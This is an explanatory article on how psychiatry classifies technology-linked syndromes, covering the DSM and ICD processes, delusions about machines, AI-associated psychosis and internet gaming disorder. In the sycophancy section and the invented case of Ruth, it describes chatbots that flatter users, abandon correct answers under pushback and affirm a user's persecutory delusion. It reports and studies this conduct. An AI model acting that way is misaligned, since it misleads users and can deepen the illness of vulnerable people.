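# How psychiatry classifies new technology-linked syndromes and what this means for AI harm research

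## How a condition gets into the diagnostic manuals

Psychiatric nosology is the classification of mental disorders and the study of how to classify them. New technologies keep producing cases that are hard to classify. Doctors have met patients who believed that machines controlled their minds, teenagers who could not stop playing online games, and others who developed tic-like attacks after watching videos of people with tics. Each time, psychiatrists had to work out whether this was a new illness or a familiar one that now involved a new technology.

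In the latest case, journalists and clinicians have described people whose delusions grew over weeks of conversation with an AI chatbot, and the press adopted the name "AI psychosis". Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, prefer "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, because the term does not imply a cause. Neither term is a recognised diagnosis.

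### What a psychiatric diagnosis is

In practice, a psychiatric diagnosis is a rule for deciding who counts as having a disorder. No blood test or brain scan can diagnose most mental disorders, so the rule lists symptoms, sets a minimum duration and degree of distress or impairment, and specifies alternative explanations that the clinician has to exclude first.

Ruth, an invented patient, is 24 and lost her job in the spring. She sleeps four hours a night, and for eight weeks she has been certain that her former employer has hacked her phone. Two new phones and a clean report from a repair shop have not changed her mind. An uncle had schizophrenia. Most nights she types her suspicions into a chatbot, which replies that her reasoning makes sense and suggests kinds of spyware that would explain what she has noticed.

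Ruth is psychotic, which means she has lost touch with reality. The main signs of psychosis are delusions, hallucinations (perceptions with no outside stimulus) and disordered thinking. Her symptom is a delusion, a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence and that her culture does not share. Au Yeung and colleagues compare the definitions in the two main manuals. Both focus on the belief's resistance to evidence, while the cultural condition comes from the ICD.

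Psychosis, like fever, is not itself a diagnosis. It occurs in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression and some brain diseases, and after taking some drugs. If the delusion is Ruth's only psychotic symptom, a clinician can diagnose delusional disorder after one month under DSM-5-TR, or after three months under ICD-11. So in week eight she may meet the DSM-5-TR criteria for the disorder but not yet the ICD-11 criteria.

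### The DSM and the ICD

The American Psychiatric Association, a professional society of doctors, has published the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) since 1952. More than 200 experts helped prepare the current edition, DSM-5-TR, according to the association's *APA Releases Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, Fifth Edition* (2022). The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), now in its eleventh edition, ICD-11. The ICD covers everything from cholera to broken bones, and mental disorders take up one of its more than twenty chapters.

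Clinicians use the DSM's criteria to diagnose patients and choose treatments, and researchers use them to decide whom to recruit. The ICD is mainly a system of codes. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) lists uses including death statistics, billing, the allocation of health resources, research and legislation. A psychiatrist in the United States may diagnose with the DSM, but the code on the insurance claim comes from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the previous ICD, and DSM-5-TR prints those codes beside its disorders. Expert witnesses also cite diagnoses in court, although the DSM includes a caution that a diagnosis does not by itself answer a legal question, such as whether a defendant was responsible for an act.

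WHO also includes leftover categories in the ICD, titled "other specified" and "unspecified", so that every patient fits somewhere. Ruth will therefore get a code, but it may not let anyone find other patients like her.

### The route into the DSM

Until recently, the American Psychiatric Association revised the whole DSM at long intervals. It now makes changes one at a time. In *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*, it invites anyone to propose changes through a website. For anything beyond a minor correction, the proposer has to explain the reasons for the change, supply data on validity, reliability and clinical usefulness, and describe the harm the change might do.

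A Steering Committee of specialists, whom the association vets for conflicts of interest, reviews the submission. If the committee finds the evidence sufficient, the association posts the proposal for public comment. The association's Board of Trustees then receives the committee's recommendation and a summary of the comments, and makes the decision.

The bar for changing the manual is deliberately high. When the website opened, the committee's chair, Paul Appelbaum, told Psychiatric News that the committee wanted substantively new and convincing data (*Portal Now Open for Making DSM a 'Living Document'*). New disorders are sometimes added, as prolonged grief disorder was in DSM-5-TR, but many proposals are more modest. One proposal open for comment in spring 2026 clarified how to record the severity of autism. It began with a query from a single clinician, according to the American Psychiatric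 Association's *View and Comment on Recently Proposed Changes to DSM-5-TR*.

DSM-5 also lists some conditions provisionally, in a section called "Conditions for Further Study." It proposes criteria for each condition, which researchers may use but clinicians should not. Internet gaming disorder has been in this section since 2013.

The manual's whole design is now under review. On 28 January 2026 a committee that the association had set up in 2024 published five papers on what should come next. As the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes it, an assessment would have four parts:

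- the patient's context, including social and environmental conditions, daily functioning and quality of life
- biomarkers and other biological factors
- the diagnosis, at varying levels of specificity and severity
- symptoms that cut across many diagnoses

The committee also wants to replace "Statistical" in the title with "Scientific". By May the new name looked settled, since Psychiatric News wrote in *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) that the manual "will be renamed". The next DSM is to be an online document that the association can update easily. WBHM (2026), a public radio station in Alabama, reported that there was no strict timeline for it.

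Psychiatric Times (2026) welcomed the plan as an unusually comprehensive rethinking of psychiatric classification. A later commentary in the same magazine, *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026), criticized the committee for largely passing over whether the diagnoses are valid. The part on context could matter most for technology-linked syndromes. A clinician could record Ruth's nights with the chatbot there without anyone having to invent a disorder, though the association's announcement does not mention chatbots.

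### The route into the ICD

Anyone can also propose a change to the ICD. The proposer submits a rationale with scientific references through an account on WHO's online platform. Expert groups on mortality statistics, illness statistics and medical science review the proposal, and a Classification and Statistics Advisory Committee tries to reach consensus. WHO makes the final decision. In a presentation to a US federal advisory committee on health statistics, Stanfill (2023) summarised the checks as scientific validity, statistical validity and a relevant use.

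A condition can enter the ICD with its own code or only as a term in the Foundation, WHO's much larger database of terms behind the published code list. The *ICD-11 change request form* from the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) has a separate option for each. A term without its own code still appears in the index, where it points to a broader category, but WHO warns that its presence there does not imply endorsement of the condition.

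When deciding whether a condition should have its own category, WHO considers its frequency in coded records, the evidence from medical specialties, the usefulness of the extra detail, continuity with earlier editions, and the need to keep the list short. Cases of a new condition without its own code are recorded under a general heading, which makes it hard to measure the frequency that would help justify a separate code.

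WHO's update schedule adds further delay. WHO updates the Foundation continuously and releases small changes every year, but it normally adds or retires main codes only every five years, to keep statistics comparable. Each country then decides how often to apply the updates, according to AIHW, Australia's health statistics agency. Stanfill saw no sign of an ICD-12, so new conditions will have to go through this cycle for the foreseeable future. WHO allows exceptions for urgent public health needs. It created emergency codes in ICD-10 for vaping-related disorder in 2019 and for COVID-19 in 2020, and the vaping code shows that harm from a consumer product can qualify.

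### Reliability, validity and usefulness

A diagnosis is reliable if two clinicians who see the same patient independently reach the same answer. Researchers usually measure this with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A diagnosis can be in the manual even if psychiatrists often disagree about who has it. Researchers measure this agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two psychiatrists each see the same 100 people and each diagnose a disorder in 20 of them, with 15 people on both lists. They agree about 90 people, the 15 they both diagnosed and the 75 neither did. Chance alone would give agreement on 68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. In the field trials for DSM-5, which Darrel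 Regier and colleagues reported in 2013, kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and only 0.28 for major depression.

Validity is harder. Two doctors can agree perfectly about who has a disorder that does not exist. In 1970 the American psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five kinds of evidence, now known as validators, that a diagnosis picks out a real and distinct illness:

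- **Clinical description.** The patients share a recognisable picture, including such things as age at onset and precipitating events.
- **Laboratory findings.** Some physical or psychological test gives consistent results in them.
- **Separation from other disorders.** The criteria keep out people who have something else.
- **Follow-up.** The patients have a similar course, and few of them turn out years later to have had a different illness.
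- **Family studies.** The same disorder runs in their families.

Robins and Guze tried the scheme on schizophrenia and concluded from follow-up and family data that patients who recovered well had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. Testing a supposed chatbot psychosis this way would mean following many people like Ruth for years. If most of them developed ordinary schizophrenia, and their relatives had it as often as the relatives of other people with schizophrenia, the case for a separate disease would be weak.

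None of the five validators requires evidence about an exposure, which is a serious gap when the supposed cause is a product. Later guidelines filled it. In 2009 Kenneth Kendler and colleagues, advising on changes for DSM-5, sorted validators into those that precede the illness, accompany it or follow it. Their list included environmental risk factors, co-occurring disorders and response to treatment. They gave most weight to family patterns, stability of the diagnosis, course and treatment response. WHO also includes environmental triggers among the features that can define a disease. Validators often conflict, and there is no formula for resolving those conflicts.

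Many accepted diagnoses would struggle to meet any of these lists if they were read strictly. Vaccaro and Potenza (2019), in *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder*, report the concern that categories both manuals present as separate blend into one another and into normal behaviour. Partly for this reason, the psychiatrists Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky argued in 2003 for judging a diagnosis's validity separately from its usefulness. A category with no natural boundary may still help a doctor predict how a patient will do or choose a treatment. Usefulness was much of the case for defining gaming disorder. Susumu Higuchi, who runs a Japanese addiction centre, told Humphreys (2019), in *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, that the lack of a clear definition obstructed treatment, policy and monitoring. This is a good reason to define the condition,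 but it isn't evidence that the condition is a distinct disease.

### Form, content and cause

Psychiatrists have long distinguished the form of a symptom from its content, largely following the German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers. Ruth's symptom has the form of a persecutory delusion, and its content is a hacked phone. A century ago, the same kind of delusion might have been about poisoned food or a hostile telephone exchange. Diagnosis rests mostly on form, so a delusion does not count as a new disorder just because it involves a new technology.

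But the chatbot may have done more than furnish the story. Imagine running Ruth's year again without it.

If a woman who became psychotic while using a chatbot would never have become psychotic without it, the chatbot was a cause, at least in the sense that her illness depended on it. If she would have become psychotic anyway some months later, after another upset, the chatbot was a trigger, which brought forward an illness she was already liable to. If she would have fallen ill on the same day but recovered in three weeks instead of six months, it was an aggravating factor. If she would have been exactly as ill for exactly as long, but believed that her employer was following her by car, it was only a pathoplastic factor, which shapes how an illness looks without causing it.

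Nobody can repeat the year without the chatbot, but the order of events narrows the possible explanations for Ruth's illness. If she first used the chatbot after the belief had become fixed, it did not start her illness, though it may have prolonged it.

The stress-vulnerability model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring set out for schizophrenia in 1977, is the usual account of how such influences combine. On this model, everyone has some lasting vulnerability to psychosis, from genes, early development and life history. An episode begins when stress exceeds what a person with that vulnerability can bear, and it may end when the stress subsides. Her uncle's history suggests that Ruth has a raised vulnerability, and unemployment and lost sleep are her sources of stress. An exposure can therefore be harmless to almost everyone and still trigger psychosis in a few. The model's weakness is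 that it fits nearly any outcome, because a vulnerability is easy to find once someone has fallen ill.

### Chatbots and sycophancy

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in fluent language. It runs on a large language model, which developers first train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then refine the model, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting it to favour the answers they rate highly. Au Yeung and colleagues trace sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, to this second stage. Raters prefer answers, accurate or not, that match their own beliefs, so the model comes to produce more of them.

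Sycophancy is more specific than politeness. In SycEval, a test built from mathematical and medical questions, models gave up a correct answer to fit a user's mistaken belief in 14.66% of cases. In SYCON-Bench, which measured how long models held a position under repeated pushback, they typically gave way within a few turns. Au Yeung and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that recent models from the leading companies were still sycophantic.

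Ruth's phone is only what her delusion is about, but the chatbot responds to what she has just written, so her suspicion and its replies can build on each other. Whether this process makes people ill, or makes ill people worse, is an empirical question. The possibility is at least a reason not to assume that a chatbot can only supply the content of a delusion.

### What can happen to a new syndrome

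In the mildest outcome, the pattern gets no label. Psychiatrists describe it in case reports, treat its subject matter as incidental and do not change the manuals. They have broadly handled delusions about machines this way.

They can also place the new pattern under an existing diagnosis, as they did with the tic-like attacks linked to social media. Ruth's doctor would do the same today, recording a psychotic disorder and mentioning the chatbot only in the notes, if at all. Treatment can go ahead on that basis, but the statistics won't show the link to the technology.

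A provisional label, such as internet gaming disorder in the DSM, gives researchers common criteria before anyone has settled whether the disorder is real. A full label, such as gaming disorder in ICD-11, brings a code and official standing. It does not have to include a theory of cause, since criteria can describe what patients do and suffer without explaining why.

The hardest label to establish is one defined by cause, such as substance-induced psychosis. WHO uses "due to" only for conditions linked by a causal sequence, uses "associated with" when it implies no causal link, and limits the number of categories with "due to" in the title. A diagnosis of psychosis due to chatbot use would therefore need evidence that the chatbot caused the illness, as well as everything an ordinary new diagnosis requires.

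## Delusions about machines, from the Air Loom to social media algorithms

Delusions about machines are the oldest technology-linked pattern, and doctors have described them for two centuries without giving them a separate diagnosis. They usually reason that a new machine changes what a delusion is about but does not make anyone ill, which is probably right for most of these cases. But there is less evidence for this than two centuries of case reports would suggest, and most of it concerns machines that could not respond to the patient.

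### The Air Loom

Bethlem Hospital, the London asylum known as Bedlam, admitted James Tilly Matthews in January 1797. Matthews was sure that a gang of seven people in a room near London Wall was controlling him with a machine called the Air Loom. The hospital's apothecary, John Haslam, published an account of these beliefs in *Illustrations of Madness* (1810), along with Matthews's own drawing of the machine.

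Matthews believed that the gang worked the Air Loom with keys and levers and fed it things such as arsenic vapour and the stench of a cesspool. The machine gave off a magnetic fluid that acted on him from a distance. In "kiteing", the gang lifted an idea into his brain, where it floated for hours and crowded out his own thoughts. "Lobster-cracking" crushed him from all sides and could kill. The gang used "brain-sayings" to talk to him silently.

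Matthews assembled all this from the science of his day. An essay by the writer Mike Jay (2014), also titled *Illustrations of Madness*, traces the machine to the chemistry of gases, the electric battery and mesmerism, a theory of healing by invisible magnetic fluid. Matthews recognised part of the Loom in an encyclopaedia's picture of an electrical battery. He had first heard of people "talking with your brains" from a fellow prisoner in France, who told him a magnet made it possible.

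According to Jay, Matthews had carried peace proposals between London and Paris during the Revolution, and the French really did imprison him for three years as a suspected English spy. Back in London, he accused a minister of treason from the public gallery of the House of Commons, and within weeks he was in Bethlem. So the spies and plots in his delusion drew on his own life, much as the machinery drew on the encyclopaedia.

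In 1809 Matthews's family went to court to get him out of Bethlem. George Birkbeck and Henry Clutterbuck, doctors who had visited him six and four times respectively, testified that he was sane. Eight other doctors then examined him together and swore that he was "in a most deranged state of intellect". Matthews stayed in Bethlem, according to Jay mainly because the Home Secretary had asked the hospital to keep him. The ten doctors disagreed about whether he was mad. Only Haslam came close to suggesting that belief in an Air Loom was a disease of its own, and he was joking. He found it distressing to enlarge the books of nosology with "calamities hitherto unheard of", such as lobster-cracking.

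### The machine as an explanation

A century later, the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk (1919), in *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia*, described machines of this kind as a regular feature of the illness. His patients spoke of boxes, cranks, wires and batteries, though none of them could say exactly how the machine worked. They believed it put thoughts into their heads or removed them, and moved their bodies. If it showed them pictures, it was usually a magic lantern or a cinematograph. Tausk noted that as scientific knowledge spread, patients drew on every force known to technology to explain the machine's powers.

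New inventions soon appeared in the delusions of asylum patients. By 1897, asylums across Europe and America had been dealing with delusions about telephones or phonographs for years, as Davies (2023) points out in *Troubled by technology*. Yet that year the pathologist Louis Waldstein wrote that the hallucinations of the insane contained nothing about these devices, and guessed that they might in twenty years.

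But many of Tausk's patients had the same complaints and no machine. Some blamed telepathy or hypnotic suggestion, and others blamed nobody and just felt that their thoughts or limbs had become strange. From his own observations and other doctors' reports, Tausk concluded that the complaints came first and that patients added the machine later to explain them. One patient, Natalija A., a 31-year-old former philosophy student, believed that a rejected suitor was tormenting her through an electrical machine in the shape of her own body. She said he had tried suggestion first and turned to the machine only when that failed.

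If Tausk was right about the order, taking the machine away would leave the illness in place, and the patient would find another explanation. However, he admitted that he had never followed the whole sequence in a single person. He also argued, largely from his interpretation of dreams, that the machine stood for the patient's genitals, but his observation about timing doesn't depend on that claim.

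*Increased feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations* reports a small modern experiment that fits the idea that the device itself matters little. Researchers asked 21 patients with psychotic disorders and 22 healthy people to imagine things while a brain-stimulation device was in place, while a hand touched them, or with neither. They also told participants whether anyone would try to influence them. Patients felt more outside influence than healthy people in every condition. The set-up and the information both strengthened the feeling, but the device had no more effect than the hand. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two.

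### The internet and *The Truman Show*

Reports of delusions about the internet began to appear in the late 1990s. A Canadian case report from 1997 described a man who believed that a neighbour was publishing his personal information online and that the internet controlled his life. In 2005 Vaughan Bell and colleagues described four British patients and found that the internet had two main roles in such delusions. Patients could use it to explain a strange experience, such as hearing voices, much as Tausk's patients had used wires and batteries. They could also believe that persecutors were reaching them through it.

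*The "Truman Show" delusion* (Gold and Gold, 2012) reported a series of patients who believed that cameras were filming their daily lives for other people's entertainment. The name comes from a 1998 film about a man who does not know that his life is a television programme. The Golds called the delusion novel but persecutory in form, and concluded that particular ideas vary with culture while the broad categories of delusion stay the same.

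Patients did not need to use a technology to have delusions about it. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 sources, reports that several psychiatrists had patients with internet delusions who were unfamiliar with the internet or even with computers. Clinics have since seen the same thing with AI. Patients can apparently pick up these themes from news and conversation alone, so the theme of a delusion is a poor guide to whether the patient has used the technology.

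Ordinary fears of technology don't simply grow with use either. In *Ever-present threats from information technology*, Mason, Stevenson and Freedman (2014) surveyed 181 people recruited outside clinics. Among the 131 who did not work in information technology, those who had used the internet for longer scored lower on "cyber-paranoia" (a correlation of −0.41). Their cyber-paranoia scores were almost unrelated to general paranoia (0.01). Some questions covered common worries, such as whether computers are harming children's brains. Older people also scored higher and used the internet less, so the survey can't show that experience protects against these fears, but it doesn't support the idea that people who use technology more are more afraid of it.

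### A century of hospital records

Case reports show that a delusion exists, but not how common it is. For that, researchers have gone back through old hospital files.

In *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*, Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008) randomly selected 120 records of patients first admitted to the city's psychiatric hospital with schizophrenia, ten from each decade, and counted the themes recorded in them. Delusions of outside influence and control, and delusions with technical themes, became more common after radio spread in the 1920s and after television spread in the 1950s. The rise was much larger after television than after radio, according to passages from the paper quoted in *In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me* (2008), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks.

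Politics also affected the content of delusions. Time's *The Psychopathology of Schizophrenia* reports that religious and magical delusions were least common between 1941 and 1980 and became more common again afterwards. A communist government discouraged religion for most of those four decades.

Another result from the Ljubljana records makes the television finding harder to interpret. The German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider had listed "first-rank symptoms" that he thought characteristic of schizophrenia. After his ideas spread in the 1950s, the proportion of these symptoms in the records rose strikingly, probably because doctors had learned to ask about them and write them down, not because patients had changed.

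Schneider's list includes the feeling that an outside force is controlling one's body or mind. This is very close to the delusion that became more common after television arrived, which was about the same time that the list gained influence. Some of the apparent effect of television may therefore be due to textbook teaching. This objection applies less to the rise in technical themes, which were not on the list. Škodlar and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small and that they had to rely on other doctors' notes. With ten records per decade, one patient changes a decade's figure by ten percentage points.

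Later writers have overstated the American evidence on technology. Cannon and Kramer (2012), in *Delusion content across the 20th century in an American psychiatric hospital*, sampled 102 patients discharged from a Pennsylvania state hospital between 1913 and 1999. About three-quarters had persecutory delusions. General delusions of persecution and beliefs about spying were both more common among the 51 patients discharged from 1950 onward than among the 51 discharged earlier. However, only 12 patients had beliefs about spying, ten from the later group and two from the earlier one, judging by the test statistic.

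No other theme differed between the two halves of the century. Cannon and Kramer describe delusions about syphilis in the early 1900s, Germans during the Second World War, Communists during the Cold War and technology in recent years, but they present these as examples, not measured trends. Bokhari and colleagues cite the study as evidence that technology-themed delusions increased across the century, which is a stronger claim than the results support. The average hospital stay also fell from about 150 months before 1950 to 30 months afterwards, so the two groups may not have been equally ill.

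### Technology in recent delusions

The most detailed recent figures come from a day programme for people with psychotic disorders at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Burns and colleagues (2025), in *The algorithm is hacked*, read the notes of all 228 patients who enrolled between December 2016 and May 2024. The notes described delusional content for 201 patients, and for 104 of them (51.7%) it involved new technology.

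The most common belief, held by 40 patients, was that someone had hacked their phone, computer or Wi-Fi. Around a quarter of the 104 patients had delusions involving social media. One man believed that Spotify playlists contained special messages for him, and another patient thought that Instagram was responding to her thoughts in real time. Twenty-one believed in hidden cameras, microphones or other devices, and 11 had a version of the Truman Show delusion. The delusions took familiar forms, most often persecution, followed by outside influence, as in the Air Loom delusion.

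Technology appeared more often in the later years. Each additional admission year raised the odds of a technology-themed delusion by about 15% (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). Odds are the chance that something is the case divided by the chance that it is not. The yearly ratio compounds, so over the eight steps from 2016 to 2024 it comes to:

1.15⁸ ≈ 3.1

Tripling the odds less than triples the share of patients. If, for example, 40% of the patients admitted in 2016 had technology-themed delusions, the odds that year were 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 3.1 gives odds of about 2, which means 67% of patients in 2024. Using the two ends of the confidence interval instead gives 42% and 85%. An increase is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

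Burns and colleagues point out that some of the rise may also have come from clinicians becoming more aware of these delusions over the years and asking about them more often, which is the Schneider problem again. Nobody had used a standard interview, and only a tenth of the records were coded independently by two researchers. The patients also all came from a single programme in one American city. They had stable housing and insurance, were not using alcohol or drugs, and were well enough for group therapy, so the 51.7% figure may not hold for people with psychosis in general.

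The definition of technology was also very broad. The study counted any mention of new technology, whatever part it played in the delusion. That covers a woman who thinks her mother is tracking her phone, a man who hears voices from speakers behind the wall, and someone who believes that an app reads minds. Some delusions that fit the definition, such as those about hidden microphones, could have occurred in 1950. Ruth, the invented patient with the hacked phone, would count even if she had never opened a chatbot. The study measured what patients talked about, not how much they used their phones or whether using them made anyone worse.

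### Why no diagnosis followed

Some psychiatrists did think they were seeing something new. One group proposed that delusions about implanted electronic chips might be a culture-bound syndrome, a pattern of illness specific to a particular culture. Others suggested that internet delusions were a distinct subtype. In 2010 Dusan Hirjak and Thomas Fuchs argued that modern technology suits the experience of schizophrenia unusually well, because its workings are hidden, it acts at any distance, it produces illusions easily and it makes mental events seem like things.

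None of these proposals led to a new diagnosis. Later writers mostly treated the technology as a pathoplastic factor, meaning that it shapes the symptoms of an illness but does not cause it. On this view, which Mason and colleagues also report, internet delusions are just "modified delusions of persecution, broadcasting, and control".

Psychiatrists had good reasons not to create a separate diagnosis. A persecutory delusion about Wi-Fi already fits the criteria for an existing disorder. It is also treated the same way, and Bokhari and colleagues found no evidence that a technological theme changes how patients respond to antipsychotic drugs. Reports on one to five patients could not supply the follow-up and family evidence needed to support a new diagnosis. A diagnosis tied to a particular device would also become outdated as technology changed.

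Technology has helped make the content of delusions less important to diagnosis. Psychiatrists used to separate "bizarre" delusions, about things that could not happen, from delusions that were possible but false, and a diagnosis of delusional disorder required the second kind. The DSM has since dropped that requirement. The belief that a stranger can track someone's movements through a small object in their pocket would once have sounded impossible, but location tracking is now an ordinary feature of phones.

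Without a label to search for, Burns and colleagues had to go through every set of notes by hand to find these patients.

### Themes and numbers

The records support the claim that delusions incorporate the technology of their time. They provide much weaker evidence about whether technology makes people ill, because the themes of delusions can change whether the number of patients rises, falls or stays the same.

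Suppose a hospital admits 100 people with psychosis in the year before television arrives, and some years later 30% of its psychotic patients have delusions about television. If it still admits 100 people a year, television may simply have replaced an older theme, such as radio or witchcraft. If it now admits 143, television might have made 43 more people ill. In both cases, a researcher who pulls ten files from each period would expect about three television delusions in the later set.

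Škodlar and colleagues sampled roughly the same number of patients from most decades, as did Cannon and Kramer. This design is sensible for studying themes, but it can't be used to detect extra cases. Counting all admissions would not settle the matter either, because the number of beds and diagnostic habits also changed over the century. All the patients were already ill enough for treatment, so none of these studies could compare people who used a technology with people who did not.

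Counting delusions by theme can also miss harm from technology. Someone who stays up every night watching television may become psychotic partly from lost sleep and believe that the neighbours are poisoning the water, but would not be counted as a television case. A man who has never used a computer but is certain that the internet controls him would be counted as a technology case.

The best evidence for the content-only view is therefore still Tausk's observation that patients have symptoms before they come to believe a machine is causing them. But this observation concerns how patients explain symptoms they already have. The machines in his patients' delusions did not exist, and Tausk was not asking whether using a real device could bring on such symptoms.

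### Machines that could not answer back

Even if radio and television never made anyone psychotic, it would not follow that every later technology is equally harmless. A television broadcast was the same for every viewer and did not respond to any of them. A patient who believed that the newsreader was talking about him had to supply the personal message himself, and he could not ask her what she meant. Matthews did converse with the Air Loom gang, but his own mind produced both sides of the conversation.

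The internet had already changed this before chatbots, because other users could reply. In 2011 Uri Nitzan and colleagues described three people in Israel with no psychiatric history who became psychotic during intense online relationships with strangers. All three were lonely or had suffered a recent loss, and they had little experience with the technology, so the relationships may have been as much a symptom of their troubles as a cause.

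Recommendation algorithms also respond to people, choosing what to show them based on what they have watched and clicked on before. The UCLA patient who believed that Instagram was reacting to her thoughts was mistaken, but it probably was reacting to what she did on the app.

A chatbot goes further because it replies in words to the belief itself. Bokhari and colleagues call AI an "unusually interactive" source of delusional themes and suggest that it may sometimes help shape the delusion as well as provide its subject. Friends and relatives could always help shape a delusion too, and some have agreed with the patient. A machine that can do this at any hour, for as long as the patient keeps typing, is new.

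This argument concerns the limits of a precedent and does not show that chatbots have made anyone ill. Researchers can at least test it more directly than they could have tested the effect of television, because chat logs preserve what the patient and the chatbot wrote, and in what order.

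## Internet gaming disorder, a provisional diagnosis in DSM-5

Delusions about machines fitted existing diagnoses, but no diagnosis in the manuals obviously covered people who played games for so many hours that they stopped sleeping, studying or going to work. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association gave this pattern a provisional name, internet gaming disorder, and listed it in DSM-5 as a condition for further study.

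### From arcade games to internet addiction

Commercial video games went on sale in the early 1970s. About ten years later, according to *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025), Ross, Finestone and Lavin published the first reports of people whose gaming was damaging their lives.

In the 1990s attention shifted to the internet as a whole. In 1998 the American psychologist Kimberly Young described "internet addiction" as a new clinical disorder, adapting the DSM's criteria for pathological gambling. Researchers in East Asia studied it extensively, and South Korea adopted "internet addiction disorder" as an official term.

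The term "internet addiction" was too broad. Someone who shops online all night and a teenager absorbed in a role-playing game could both count as internet addicts, though they may have little in common besides using the internet. Starcevic and Aboujaoude argue that "addiction" may be the right word for only a minority of these people. Much of what researchers called internet addiction was probably gaming. Vaccaro and Potenza report that the highest rate in South Korea was among middle-school boys, and that online games made up 67% of those boys' recreational internet use.

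### Why the committee chose gaming

For DSM-5, the association asked its twelve-member work group on substance use to consider "behavioural addictions", meaning addictions to an activity rather than a drug. The group reviewed research on gambling, internet gaming, general internet use, work, shopping and exercise. It moved gambling disorder into the chapter on addictions. It voted to include internet gaming provisionally and to leave out the others.

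Four members of the group and ten other researchers later explained the decision in *An international consensus for assessing internet gaming disorder* (Petry, Rehbein and colleagues, 2014). They say that the group found more than 250 publications on the problem, under various names. Some described seizures and deaths after people had played for days without enough sleep or food. The few studies that compared gaming with other online activities suggested that it differed from social media use or pornography in how common the problems were, who had them and how much harm they did.

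The committee could have chosen a broader diagnosis, since an early online draft of DSM-5 had discussed "internet use disorder". Its evidence was also less specific to gaming than the final name suggests, because some of the studies it relied on had grouped gaming with other internet use. The criteria came largely from *Proposed diagnostic criteria for internet addiction*, a 2010 paper by Ran Tao and colleagues in China. Petry and colleagues warn researchers not to apply the gaming criteria to other internet use without testing them there first, but the committee had done much the same in reverse when it applied criteria for internet addiction to gaming.

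### Nine criteria and 256 ways to meet them

The DSM-5 proposal requires at least five of these nine criteria within twelve months, and the gaming must also cause significant impairment or distress:

1. Preoccupation: the person keeps thinking about games, even when not playing.
2. Withdrawal: the person becomes irritable, anxious or sad when unable to play.
3. Tolerance: the person needs to spend more and more time on games.
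4. Loss of control: the person has tried to limit gaming and failed.
5. Loss of interest: gaming has displaced earlier hobbies and entertainment.
6. Continued use: the person keeps playing despite knowing about the problems it causes.
7. Deception: the person has lied to relatives, therapists or others about the amount of play.
8. Escape: the person plays to relieve a bad mood, such as guilt or anxiety.
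9. Serious loss: the person has risked or lost an important relationship, job or educational opportunity because of gaming.

Clinicians need some judgement to apply these criteria. According to Petry and colleagues, a child who has an angry outburst when a parent disconnects the internet mid-game is not in withdrawal. Being late for school falls under the criterion for continued use, while failing a course falls under the one for serious loss.

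Any five criteria will do, and so will any six, seven, eight or all nine. The number of qualifying combinations is therefore:

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

The first figure is the number of ways to choose five criteria from nine, the second is the number of ways to choose six, and so on. Two people who each meet five of the nine criteria must share at least one but may share no others. For example, if one player meets the first five on the list and another meets the last five, both have the same diagnosis but share only a loss of interest in other hobbies. Of the 256 combinations, 93 do not include failed attempts to cut down on gaming.

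In *Internet gaming disorder* (2017), Starcevic objects that a single name covers both people who barely have a disorder and people with a severe addiction. He also finds the threshold of five criteria somewhat arbitrary and possibly too low. Petry and colleagues say the committee chose a cautious threshold because a lower one would have diagnosed people whose lives gaming had not seriously harmed.

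The 256 possible combinations of symptoms are a weaker objection than they first appear. Symptoms tend to occur together, so some combinations will be common and others may never occur. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* points out that most DSM-5 diagnoses also allow mixed sets of symptoms. The requirement for impairment or distress also excludes people who only meet five criteria. A more serious question is whether the individual criteria are signs of illness.

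### Borrowed criteria and keen players

Each of the nine criteria for internet gaming disorder has a counterpart in the DSM's criteria for gambling disorder, substance use disorders or both. Using similar criteria made sense if excessive gaming was an addiction, but that was disputed. The criteria also risked treating ordinary features of an absorbing hobby as symptoms.

Twenty-eight researchers made this case in *Working towards an international consensus on criteria for assessing internet gaming disorder* (Griffiths, van Rooij et al., 2016), a reply to Petry's group. They compared preoccupied gamers to friends who meet several times a week to discuss their football team. For a serious player, thinking about tactics between games is part of playing well. One young man Griffiths had studied upgraded his computer 11 times in two years. This could be a form of tolerance, or he may just have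 wanted to run the latest games. A player's wish to play less may come from parents who disapprove of gaming, and a child who stops may lose contact with friends who play. The researchers also disagreed among themselves and could not settle on better wording for the criteria.

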